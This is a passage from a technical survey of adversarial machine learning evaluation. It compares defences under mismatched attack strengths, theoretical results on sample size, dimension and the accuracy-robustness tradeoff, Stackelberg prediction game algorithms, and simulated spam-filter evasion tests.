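| 0 | 0.1 or 0.3 (1.000; 1.000) | 0.1 (0.928; 0.932) | 0.1 (0.882; 0.881) | 0.1 (0.814; 0.874) |
| 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.3 (1.000; 0.999) | 0.1 (0.884; 0.859) | 0.3 (0.864; 0.809) | 0.1 (0.790; 0.769) |
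| 0.5 | 0.3 (0.997; 0.751) | 0.3 (0.807; 0.715) | 0.7 (0.841; 0.742) | 0.3 (0.732; 0.644) |
| 0.7 | 0.5 (0.930; 0.502) | 0.3 (0.687; 0.575) | 0.7 (0.814; 0.680) | 0.5 (0.658; 0.534) |

On both the artificial and real data, the best C_f does not fall in any column as the attack grows, and some adversary-aware rule beats the ordinary SVM on all four datasets at attack strengths of 0.3 to 0.7. However, a value of C_f that works well on one dataset can fail on another. C_f = 0.7 is the best setting on Spambase at f_attack = 0.5, though its lead over 0.3 and 0.5 is within the noise, but it gives every input the same label on the overlapping Gaussians and on Webspam. The two real datasets differ from each other as much as they differ from the artificial ones.

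A designer who does not know the actual strength could average each row over a range of strengths. Scionis and colleagues propose a similar measure for image classifiers. They divide the area under a defence's attack-strength curve by the area for a hypothetical defence that matches the best real defence on each image. When the four strengths in the table are weighted equally, C_f = 0.5 has the best average on the separated Gaussians and 0.1 has the best on Webspam. The averages for 0.1 and 0.3 are nearly equal on the overlapping Gaussians, as are those for all settings from 0.3 to 0.7 on Spambase. Averaging makes the choice less sensitive to any single strength, but equal weights are a guess about how often attacks of each strength will occur.

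Zhou and colleagues advise keeping C_f at 0.3 or below, which is poor advice for two of the four datasets. On the separated Gaussians, following it loses 29 points at f_attack = 0.7, and on Webspam a C_f of 0.3 lowers performance by 11 points when there is no attack. They also suggest starting from a value that copes with the attacks domain experts consider likely, and raising it until cross-validation performance begins to deteriorate. On the separated Gaussians this would lead to about 0.5, which is a good choice. On Webspam, even a C_f of 0.1 lowers performance by six points when there is no attack.

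### The restrained model and the position of zero

The restrained model avoids the collapse on the separated Gaussians because its assumed attacker never moves malicious inputs beyond the legitimate average, so the classes cannot change places. With C_δ = 0.3 it scores 0.994 without an attack and 0.954 at f_attack = 0.7, better than any free-range setting. Its performance still depends on C_δ. At f_attack = 0.7, C_δ = 0.9 scores 0.505, about the same as the ordinary SVM, and C_δ = 0.1 loses 12 points without an attack. Zhou and colleagues are therefore too generous in claiming solid performance for every value of C_δ.

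They fixed C_δ at 1 and varied C_ξ for both the overlapping Gaussians and Webspam. They describe Webspam as similar to the overlapping set and Spambase as well separated. Accuracy on clean data gives little support to this grouping. The ordinary SVM scores about 0.88 on Spambase, 0.87 on Webspam and 0.93 on the overlapping Gaussians, although the Spambase classifiers were trained on only 230 emails. Webspam and the overlapping set behave alike under the free-range model but not under the restrained model.

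| Assumed strength (C_δ = 1) | Overlapping Gaussians, f_attack = 0 | 0.5 | Webspam, f_attack = 0 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.930 | 0.714 | 0.871 | 0.659 |
| C_ξ = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.718 | 0.873 | 0.699 |
| C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.855 | 0.772 |
| C_ξ = 0.7 | 0.930 | 0.717 | 0.841 | 0.773 |
| C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.932 | 0.719 | 0.822 | 0.749 |

The defence gains less than one point on the overlapping Gaussians at f_attack = 0.5, but about 11 on Webspam. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small gain to the overlap, which makes the classes hard to tell apart with or without an attack. But the free-range model with C_f = 0.3 gains nine points on the same Gaussian data at the same attack strength, so the overlap left room for a larger gain than the restrained model achieved.

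The formula suggests a different explanation, which is that features cannot move across zero when C_δ = 1. If a feature is positive in the malicious input and negative in the target, the distance between them equals the sum of their absolute values, so the fraction in the bracket is 1 and the bracket is zero. Zhou and colleagues mention this when they introduce the model, yet they added C_ξ because they thought that even C_δ = 1 would allow too much movement for classes close to the boundary. They do not list the means of the overlapping classes, but their plots run from about −0.25 to 0.25 on one axis and from −0.4 to 0.3 on the other. If the two centres lie on opposite sides of zero, most malicious points cannot move during training, whatever the value of C_ξ, and the result is almost an ordinary SVM.

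This is an inference, but the results fit it. On the overlapping set, raising C_ξ from 0.1 to 0.9 changes accuracy by no more than 0.005 at any strength, with no trend, as expected if C_ξ multiplied zero. On Webspam, where counts are never negative, the same change moves accuracy by up to 12 points. Spambase shows a milder form of the effect. When a word is absent from a spam message, the bracket equals 1 − C_δ, so at C_δ = 0.9 the assumed attacker can add only a tenth of the missing amount. At f_attack = 0.5, that setting scores 0.766, compared with 0.761 for the ordinary SVM and 0.849 for C_δ = 0.5.

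Adding 1 to every value of both features would test this explanation, because it leaves the classes exactly as hard to separate but changes what the restrained attacker can do. Before the shift, a malicious value of 0.1 cannot move at all towards a target of −0.1. Afterwards the values are 1.1 and 0.9, and the attacker can cover 90% of the gap. If the explanation is right, the defence should start to work on the shifted data. Its failure on the overlapping Gaussians is probably due more to where the experimenters put zero than to the overlap between the classes.

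Zhou and colleagues also report that the restrained model loses nothing on Webspam when there are no attacks. This is true for C_ξ = 0.1 and 0.3, but the model loses three points at 0.7 and five at 0.9 (0.822 against 0.871), which is more than the noise. The same claim for the overlapping Gaussians is correct at every setting, but little loss is to be expected there because the defence does almost nothing. Their claim that the restrained model consistently beats the ordinary SVM on Webspam under attack matches the results.

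### The strongest attack and the value of a message

At f_attack = 1 every method in the artificial tests scores 0.500. Each malicious point has become an exact copy of a random legitimate point, so any classifier flags the same share q of both classes, apart from chance. If malicious inputs make up a share p of the data, accuracy is

$$p\,q+(1-p)(1-q)$$

With p = 0.5 this equals 0.5 for every q. No training method could do better.

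The real datasets are unbalanced, so differences in accuracy at this strength reflect how often a rule flags an item, not how well it resists attack. On Webspam, where most pages are spam, the rule that flags everything scores highest, at 0.606, and the ordinary SVM scores 0.427. On Spambase, where most emails are legitimate, rules that flag fewer emails score higher, and all the two-class SVMs score between 0.579 and 0.598.

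They also concern messages that nobody would send. As Kantarcioglu and Xi note, attack objects become harmless once they resemble legitimate ones closely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a message moved a fraction f towards a legitimate one keeps 1 − f of its value to the sender. On the separated Gaussians, the ordinary SVM misses about half of the malicious points at f_attack = 0.5 and nearly all at 0.7, so the sender's average gain is 0.25 of a message's full value at 0.5 and 0.30 at 0.7. At f_attack = 1 the gain is zero. Against the rule with C_f = 0.5, the gain at 0.7 is about 0.04. The harm is therefore greatest somewhere below f_attack = 1, although accuracy keeps falling up to that point.

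### When stronger attacks are easier to detect

Miller and colleagues give a different reason why stronger attacks may not succeed more often. A larger change is more likely to push an input across the classifier's boundary, but it also makes the input more unusual. If the system includes an anomaly detector, which rejects inputs unlike normal data, an attack has to fool the classifier and get past the detector. Miller and colleagues call the share of attacks that do both the effective success rate, and argue that it can peak at a moderate strength.

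The example uses CIFAR-10 and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for small changes to an image. The detector compares activity inside the neural network with what is normal for each class. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, the effective success rate peaked at about 13% and then declined as the attack grew stronger. When the attacker knew both, the peak was about 25%. At that strength, nearly all the altered images fooled the classifier, but the detector caught roughly three quarters of them.

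The experiment dates from 2019 or earlier and involves one attack and one detector, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. They also depend on the detection threshold the operator chooses. A stricter detector would lower the peak and reject more unaltered images. The argument about the shape of the curve depends on what "strength" means, not on those numbers. An attacker with a budget of ε can always make a smaller change. If performance is the worst result over all changes up to ε, a larger budget can never help the defender, and the curve is flat after the attacker's best point. The decline appears when the attacker has to use the full budget, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

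The direction of the change also matters. Larger distortions make a photograph less like normal photographs and therefore easier to detect. Zhou and colleagues' test attack makes spam more like legitimate mail, so a stronger attack would be harder to detect with a detector trained on legitimate mail, and at f_attack = 1 no difference remains to detect. Adding a detector would therefore probably not produce a peak in their tests, though it might if attackers disguised spam with odd punctuation.

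### Recent tests with mismatched budgets

Some recent work on neural networks repeats the comparison with worst-case attacks. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing. The attacker could change each pixel by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack took 20 steps, each in the direction that raised the loss, and restarted three times from random points.

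| Assumed ε | Actual ε = 0 | Actual ε = 0.1 | Actual ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.916 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.860 | 0.730 | 0.084 |
| 0.2 | 0.844 | 0.753 | 0.682 |

At an actual attack strength of 0.2, a network trained for 0.1 scores 60 points lower than one trained for 0.2. Overestimating the strength does much less harm. The network trained for 0.2 scores seven points lower than the ordinary network when there is no attack, and at an actual strength of 0.1 it does slightly better than the network trained for that strength. Durgule concludes that robustness is specific to the budget, but the table supports this only for attacks stronger than expected.

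These results are not enough to conclude that overestimating attack strength is safe. Durgule gave unaltered images half the weight in training, which probably limited the loss of clean accuracy, and the network could still recognise most of the clothes at the largest assumed budget. Zhou and colleagues would also have found that overestimating does almost no harm if they had stopped at C_f = 0.5 on the separated Gaussians.

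In theory, there is a reason to train against a somewhat stronger attack than one expects. When the distribution is known exactly, as in the worked example, the right assumed strength is the actual one. With a finite training set, however, robustness on the training examples does not fully carry over to new ones. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that the training budget generally has to exceed the test budget to ensure robustness on test data. Its experiment used networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and attacked them with smaller budgets. The proposed method beat the alternatives, but all the networks had the same training budget, so the experiment does not show whether a training budget equal to the test budget would have done worse.

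Of two other studies, one reports a smaller loss from assuming too weak an attack, and the other a steady benefit from assuming a stronger one. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) concerns single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. A network repaired with a budget of 10/255 let fewer than 1% of attacks at 5/255 succeed. At 15/255 the average success rate was 11.5%, compared with 91.3% without the repair. This is a much gentler decline than Durgule's, but a single pattern that has to work on many images is a weaker attack than a change computed for each one. *Band Together* (2026) tests a recommender system against sellers who alter an item's pictures and text so that more users see it. It covers all 16 combinations of four assumed and four actual budgets, from 2.5% to 10%, and a larger assumed budget consistently reduced the attacker's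 gain. That result doesn't measure whether users get worse recommendations when nobody attacks.

A far more pessimistic result comes from strategic classification, where people change their features at a cost, as the families did by buying books. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that, however small the error in the assumed costs, for some distributions a classifier that would be perfect under those costs does no better than chance under the true ones. Errors do the most damage when they concern changes that cost little. In the school example, a family could buy 10 more books if the price fell from 0.05 to 0.04, but 100 more if it fell from 0.02 to 0.01.

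The theorem's result can occur on a distribution chosen to produce it. On the separated Gaussians, which have a wide gap between the classes, changing C_f from 0.3 to 0.5 at f_attack = 0.5 changes accuracy by 0.001. Neither result is typical. The harm from a wrong guess depends on how many inputs lie between the learned boundary and the one that is right for the true costs.

All these grids also treat the actual strength as independent of the learner's choice. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) drops that assumption and models manipulation costs that are uncertain and change in response to the decision rule. Lax oversight, for example, can lower these costs and so make manipulation more common. The learner's choice of assumed strength may therefore also change the actual strength.

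## What synthetic data show about sample size, dimension and class separation

Besides attack strength, the experimenter in a synthetic test sets the number of training examples, the number of features and the distance between classes. Theorists have varied all three, usually assuming that the learner knows the attacker's budget, and have used the results to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. Measurements on real images have since supported some of these explanations and weakened others.

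### Sample size

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples a learner needs with and without an attacker. Its first distribution has two equally common Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^{1/4}. In high dimensions, a single feature is nearly useless, but all the features together separate the classes well. One labelled example is enough to classify unaltered inputs with at most 1% error. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear rule.

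An attacker who can move every feature by ε makes the task much harder:

$$n \ge c_1\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}\;\;\text{is enough},\qquad n \le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\;\text{is too few for any method}$$

Here n is the number of examples, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. In the first case, averaging the labelled examples gives a linear rule with at most 1% robust error, if ε is at most a quarter and not extremely small. In the second case, the expected robust error is nearly 50%, about the same as giving every input the same label.

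The accuracy formula from the worked example, adjusted for the larger noise, shows what the extra examples are used for. Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 and σ is 6.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On an unaltered input, the errors in the 10,000 weights largely cancel out. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the noise adds to that sum. An ε of 0.25, about 4% of a feature's standard deviation, is therefore enough to make the rule worse than guessing.

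The impossibility result holds for all methods because a small sample leaves θ too uncertain. The best estimate of θ then has small coordinates. If none exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Given only those examples, the two altered classes have the same distribution, so no rule can tell them apart. The attacker makes the same change to every input in a class and doesn't need to know the classifier.

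In the second distribution, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is proportional to d^{-1/4}. One example is again enough without an attack. Linear rules again need roughly √d examples to withstand a budget comparable to τ, and no linear rule can withstand a budget above 3τ. A nonlinear rule avoids both limits by first replacing each feature with its sign. A change smaller than 1 cannot flip a sign, so this step undoes the attack and one example is again enough.

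This contrast can be tested on real data. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a thresholding step should reduce the number of training examples needed, but it should do little for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues built such a step into the first layer of their networks. On MNIST, the networks then needed far fewer examples for good robust accuracy. Even without adversarial training, the layer also gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it made no significant difference.

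Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. The networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one, and on SVHN clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These results support a gap in the number of examples needed, but they don't test the √d rate, because the experiments varied the number of images and not the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues also note that real images may have much less noise than the model assumes, and that a method with suitable prior knowledge could succeed with fewer examples than the bound requires.

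In 2018 the best published network for CIFAR-10 classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images, with a clean accuracy of about 87%. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the dataset was too small. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% against a stronger set of attacks, after adding millions of generated images to the training set. The generators used in such work usually learn from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so they add no new observations. The improvement therefore suggests that the methods of 2018 left much of the information in those photographs unused.

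### When more data make a robust model worse

More training examples can also lower clean accuracy. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, trained linear rules against an attacker and tested them on unaltered inputs from two Gaussian classes. They used a linear loss, −y(w·x), and limited each weight to the range from −W to W. They report that more data always lower the test loss when the attacker's budget is small. When the budget is just below the feature means, the loss falls, rises and falls again as examples are added, a pattern called double descent. When the budget is at least as large as every mean, the loss eventually rises and does not fall again.

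The rise under a strong attack occurs because the best robust rule, as in the worked example, ignores a feature whose mean is below the attacker's budget. A learner with few examples may overestimate the mean and keep the feature, which helps on unaltered inputs. With more data, the learner corrects this mistake and loses clean accuracy. It gets better at resisting the attack it was trained for, but the test does not include that attack.

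The double descent, however, comes from an error in the formula for the trained weights. Min and colleagues take this formula from an earlier paper, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. For a feature with estimated mean u, the learner should choose the weight w that maximises wu − ε|w|. If |u| is less than ε, the best weight is zero, but the published formula, W·sign(u − ε·sign(u)), gives the largest possible weight with the wrong sign. If u is 0.5 and ε is 1, that weight scores −1.5W, while a zero weight scores 0. With the correct weights, each added example lowers the expected loss whenever the budget is below the feature means, so the middle regime disappears from this model. For budgets above the means, the loss still rises eventually, but only to zero, the loss of a rule that ignores its input.

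Simulations that don't use this formula give the claim some support. In one setting, the data had a single feature with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the loss counted misclassifications. As the amount of data grew, the test error fell for budgets up to 0.5, rose and then fell for budgets between 0.7 and 1, and kept rising for larger budgets. For a support vector machine with two features, both with a mean of 1, more data began to raise the test loss at a budget somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7.

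Min and colleagues also prove that, if the adversary's budget is large enough, more training data always increase misclassifications on a distribution they call the Manhattan model. It has N columns, each with one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a boundary height for each column, and a tie-breaking rule puts it at zero where there are no training examples. If the budget exceeds 2μ, protecting a positive training point means lowering the boundary below the negative point in the same column, which is then misclassified. Each newly sampled column therefore adds an error. But the untrained classifier is perfect only because the tie-breaking rule happens to put the boundary in the right place, and Min and colleagues consider the model unlikely to suit real problems.

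They report no tests of these results on real images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, using 36 existing image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test images with colour shifts, geometric masks, inserted objects and common corruptions, and added artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. They then measured how often images that a model had classified correctly became misclassified. This rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data.

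Most of that effect may come from model size, because larger models tend to have larger training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, this reduces the estimated benefit of data from about 13 points to 2. The models also differ in architecture and in how carefully their makers selected the images, so the fit cannot isolate the effect of either factor. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is among CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. Among those with the same architecture, the ones trained on more data were almost always more robust.

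None of this refutes the synthetic results, because the 36 models had no adversarial training of the kind Schmidt and Min studied, and the attacks did not search for the worst change within a budget. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. Testing Min and colleagues' claim would require training the same network at several budgets on growing subsets of one dataset and plotting its clean accuracy.

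### Dimension

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests a neural network on a problem with an obvious solution. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, in 500 dimensions. A rule that checks whether an input's length exceeds 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and moving a point by less than 0.15 cannot change the result. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search along the spheres found misclassified points close to ordinary ones.

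They proved that any classifier with even a small error rate on such a sphere must have errors near most points. If it misclassifies a share q of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-q)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The argument uses the fact that, among all error regions of a given size, a single round cap stays as far as possible from the rest of the sphere. In high dimensions almost all the surface lies close to any given equator, so even a small cap is not far from a typical point. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the average distance at no more than about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million raises it only to about 0.23, still less than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. With 50,000 dimensions, the second figure would be about 0.02.

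The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, such as the rule based on length. Schmidt and colleagues note that the distribution has only one degree of freedom and suspect that the choice of network makes the problem hard. Their own Gaussian model is hard because information is missing, and no choice of network can supply it.

The theorem can explain something about photographs only if they are spread out like points on a sphere. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* by looking for a set that contains a given share of the images, say 1%, and grows as little as possible when expanded to include every image within ε of it. If even the set that grows least expands to cover nearly all the images, every classifier with a 1% error rate is easy to attack. If some set hardly grows, a classifier that erred only on that set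 would be robust. They searched among unions of simple shapes, using one part of the data to find a set and another to measure it.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found sets that grew far less than the error rates of the best robust classifiers would suggest. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched more efficiently by dividing the space with a single flat boundary, and found sets that grew even less. They concluded that concentration of the data does not explain why current classifiers are vulnerable. This is a good argument against applying the sphere theorem to these images, because one set that does not grow is a counterexample.

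An invented example shows how the theorem's conclusion can fail for images. Suppose average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12, and a classifier errs only on the brightest 1% of images. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.031 can shift an image's brightness by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This increases the share of images within reach of an error from 1% to only about 1.9%. The increase can be this small because photographs, unlike points on a sphere, vary far more in some directions than in others, and the errors can lie along a direction of high variation.

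The measurements estimate how much robustness the spread of the images permits, which may be more than any classifier can achieve. The sets of images are chosen without using the labels, and no real classifier would err on exactly the brightest images. Zhang and Evans (2022), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, therefore considered only sets of images whose labels people tend to disagree on, since classifiers make more of their errors there. This restriction can only lower the estimate of achievable robustness. It brings the estimate closer to the robustness of real classifiers, but there may still be no learning method that reaches it.

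### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

In Schmidt's Gaussian model, a learner with enough data gets both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution where no amount of data achieves this. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim N(\eta y,\,1)$$

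The first feature is strong, and the other d are weak. This resembles the example with 17 features, except that the strong feature is wrong in a fixed share of cases. Suppose p is 0.95, there are 1,000 weak features and η is 0.095. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy, and the sum of the weak ones gives 99.9%. An attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.19, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The accuracy of the sum then falls to 0.1%, while the strong feature alone still gives 95%.

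The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p at 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Inputs with a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1 illustrate why. Without an attack, most of them come from class −1, where they make up 5% of the inputs, so an accurate classifier has to label them −1. After the attack, the same combination makes up 95% of class +1. Each percentage point of clean error on this combination can therefore add at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

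Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training also lowered the clean accuracy of image networks, and offered the theorem as an explanation. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) responded in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring how far apart the classes are in real image sets. For each dataset, they found the closest pair of training images with different labels, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel.

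| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every case the distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker can't move an image halfway to the other class. A rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearest point would therefore classify all these images correctly, with or without an attack. Yang and colleagues proved that such a rule exists whenever the classes are separated in this way, and that it can be a function whose output changes only gradually with its input. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to training methods that don't produce such functions or don't generalize to new images.

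The reply shows that the labelled images in these datasets do not force a choice between clean and robust accuracy at these budgets. This does not contradict the theorem, because the weak features are Gaussian, so the two classes overlap and the condition in Yang and colleagues' proof fails for that distribution.

Their measurement also can't show that photographs are free of the conflict in the theorem, because a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 1,000 weak features each, two examples from different classes differ by random noise in every weak feature, and at least one of those 1,000 differences is almost always large. The closest such pair would almost certainly be more than 3 apart, although the attacker's budget is only 0.19. The sample looks well separated, yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on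 new inputs from the distribution. In high dimensions, the distance between sampled points reveals little about whether the classes overlap.

Human vision provides better evidence that images allow both, since people recognise most photographs, though not all, after small changes to the pixels. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people. The attack had changed what these images showed, so it makes little sense to expect a classifier to give the original label.

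The reply also leaves the practical problem unsolved. The rule in the proof compares pixels with the nearest training image, which is a poor way to recognise new photographs, so it cannot replace a trained network. Better methods have raised the clean accuracy of robust networks on CIFAR-10, from 87% in 2018 to about 94% for the 2024 network with 74% robust accuracy, but ordinary networks still do better on unaltered images.

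### Computing cost

Synthetic data can also show how long a method takes as problems grow. Work on Stackelberg prediction games uses them mainly for this purpose. The attacker in these games is a data provider, and finding the learner's best predictor is generally intractable. The special case in which both sides have squared losses can be solved exactly. The learner wants a linear predictor w to output the true value y, the provider wants it to output z, and changing an input costs the provider γ times the squared length of the change. The provider's best response then has a simple form, which turns the learner's problem into

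$$\min_w\;\sum_i\left(\frac{w\cdot x_i+\alpha z_i}{1+\alpha}-y_i\right)^2\qquad\text{with }\;\alpha=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma}$$

The fraction is the prediction after manipulation, which is a weighted average of the prediction without manipulation and the provider's target. Larger weights in w, or a lower cost γ, move it closer to the target.

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding solved this problem in 2020 by repeatedly narrowing an interval that contains the optimal value. Each step required solving a semidefinite program, a computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation, and a typical problem took about 30 steps. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that one semidefinite program is enough, and reduced it to a second-order cone program, which takes much less computation to solve. In 2022 a change of variables turned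 the task into an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, preprint, April 2026) solves this version by alternately solving a linear system and projecting onto the sphere. It factorises the system's matrix once and reuses the factorisation at every step.

| Claim | Data | What the test measured |
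|---|---|---|
| 2021 method up to 20,000 times faster than the 2020 method | Synthetic | Running time |
| 2021 method about 1,000 times faster | Blog posts | Running time |
| 2021 method predicts better than ridge regression | Wine ratings and blog posts, simulated provider | Prediction error after manipulation |
| 2026 method up to 500 times faster than the 2021 method | Synthetic, almost all entries zero | Running time |
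| 2026 method about twice as fast | Synthetic, few or no zeros | Running time |
| 2026 method matches the 2021 optimum to within 0.01% | Wine, building and insurance data | Optimality |

The largest speed-up excludes the time for a matrix decomposition that the cone program needs first. On a synthetic problem with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the 2020 method took 7,496 seconds and the cone program took 0.37, plus 0.41 for the decomposition. With the decomposition included, the cone program was about 9,700 times faster. The 2026 method was slower than an existing iterative method on sparse data with 30,000 features and 90,000 examples (9.0 seconds compared with 2.8), but faster when there were half as many examples as features.

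Only the comparison with ridge regression, a standard method that ignores the provider, concerns robustness. Wang and colleagues used 1,599 red wines with quality scores and 52,397 records of blog posts with comment counts. Their simulated wine provider wanted any wine below a threshold of 6, or 8 in the severe version, to score at the threshold. The blog provider wanted the predicted number of comments to be 5 or 10 too low. The three exact methods had the lowest prediction error on both datasets. Since all three solve the same problem, this advantage comes from modelling the provider, not from the faster algorithm. Wei and colleagues used real data to check running times and optimal values, and did not report prediction errors.

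Wang and colleagues tried 40 values of the cost γ but did not report what happens when the provider's cost differs from the one the learner assumed. Suppose the honest prediction for a wine is 5, the provider wants 8, and the learner assumes α is 1. The learner then expects a manipulated prediction of 6.5. If manipulation costs half as much as the learner thinks, α is 2 and the prediction rises to 7. Faster algorithms make it practical to test such errors over a range of costs. At the synthetic problem size above, training for 40 assumed costs would take about 83 hours with the 2020 method and half a minute with the cone program.

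## Real datasets with simulated attacks

In a test with real data and simulated attacks, the experimenter still decides what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues turned this kind of test into a general procedure and tried it on spam filtering, identity checks and network intrusion detection.

### The procedure, step by step

An experimenter starts by choosing a dataset and splitting it. For the spam test, Biggio and colleagues used TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They took the first 20,000 by date, trained filters on the earlier half and tested them on the later half. A random split would have trained the filters on some emails sent after the ones used to test them.

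The next step is the threat model, which in this framework covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. Here the attacker wants as much spam as possible to get through and knows every weight in the filter. The attacker can add or disguise up to a set number of words in each spam message, but can't change legitimate mail or the training data. The strategy is therefore to make the permitted change that lowers the filter's spam score most. Because the filters are linear and record only whether each word is present, the program can find this change exactly, as in the Gaussian worked example. It edits the ones and zeros that represent each message, without producing the text of an altered email.

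A threat model also has to say how many malicious inputs change at all. Biggio and colleagues write the distribution of each class as a mixture:

$$p(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y,A{=}1)\,P(A{=}1\mid y)+p(x\mid y,A{=}0)\,P(A{=}0\mid y)$$

Here A is 1 for an altered input and 0 for an unaltered one. In the spam test the attacker alters every spam message, which is the worst case. Suppose a hypothetical filter catches 95% of unaltered spam and 20% of altered spam. It would catch 20% of all spam if attackers altered every message, but 72.5% if they altered only 30% of messages.

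The program then generates altered test sets for a range of attack strengths and scores every model on each. Biggio and colleagues compared two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. They scored each filter on how much spam it caught at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well. All of their scores fell to zero once the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words, but as the scores fell, logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed clearly ahead of the others, an advantage that tests on unaltered mail alone would not have revealed.

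The last step in testing an adversary-aware predictor is to run an ordinary model through the same procedure, with and without the attack. The program has to compute a new attack for each model, as it did for the eight filters, because changes aimed at one model may do little harm to another.

The spam in TREC 2007 came from people who were already trying to beat the filters of the time, so an attack strength of zero means that the simulation made no further changes. The experimenter knows how many words the program altered, but not how much the original messages differed from what spammers would have written if there were no filters.

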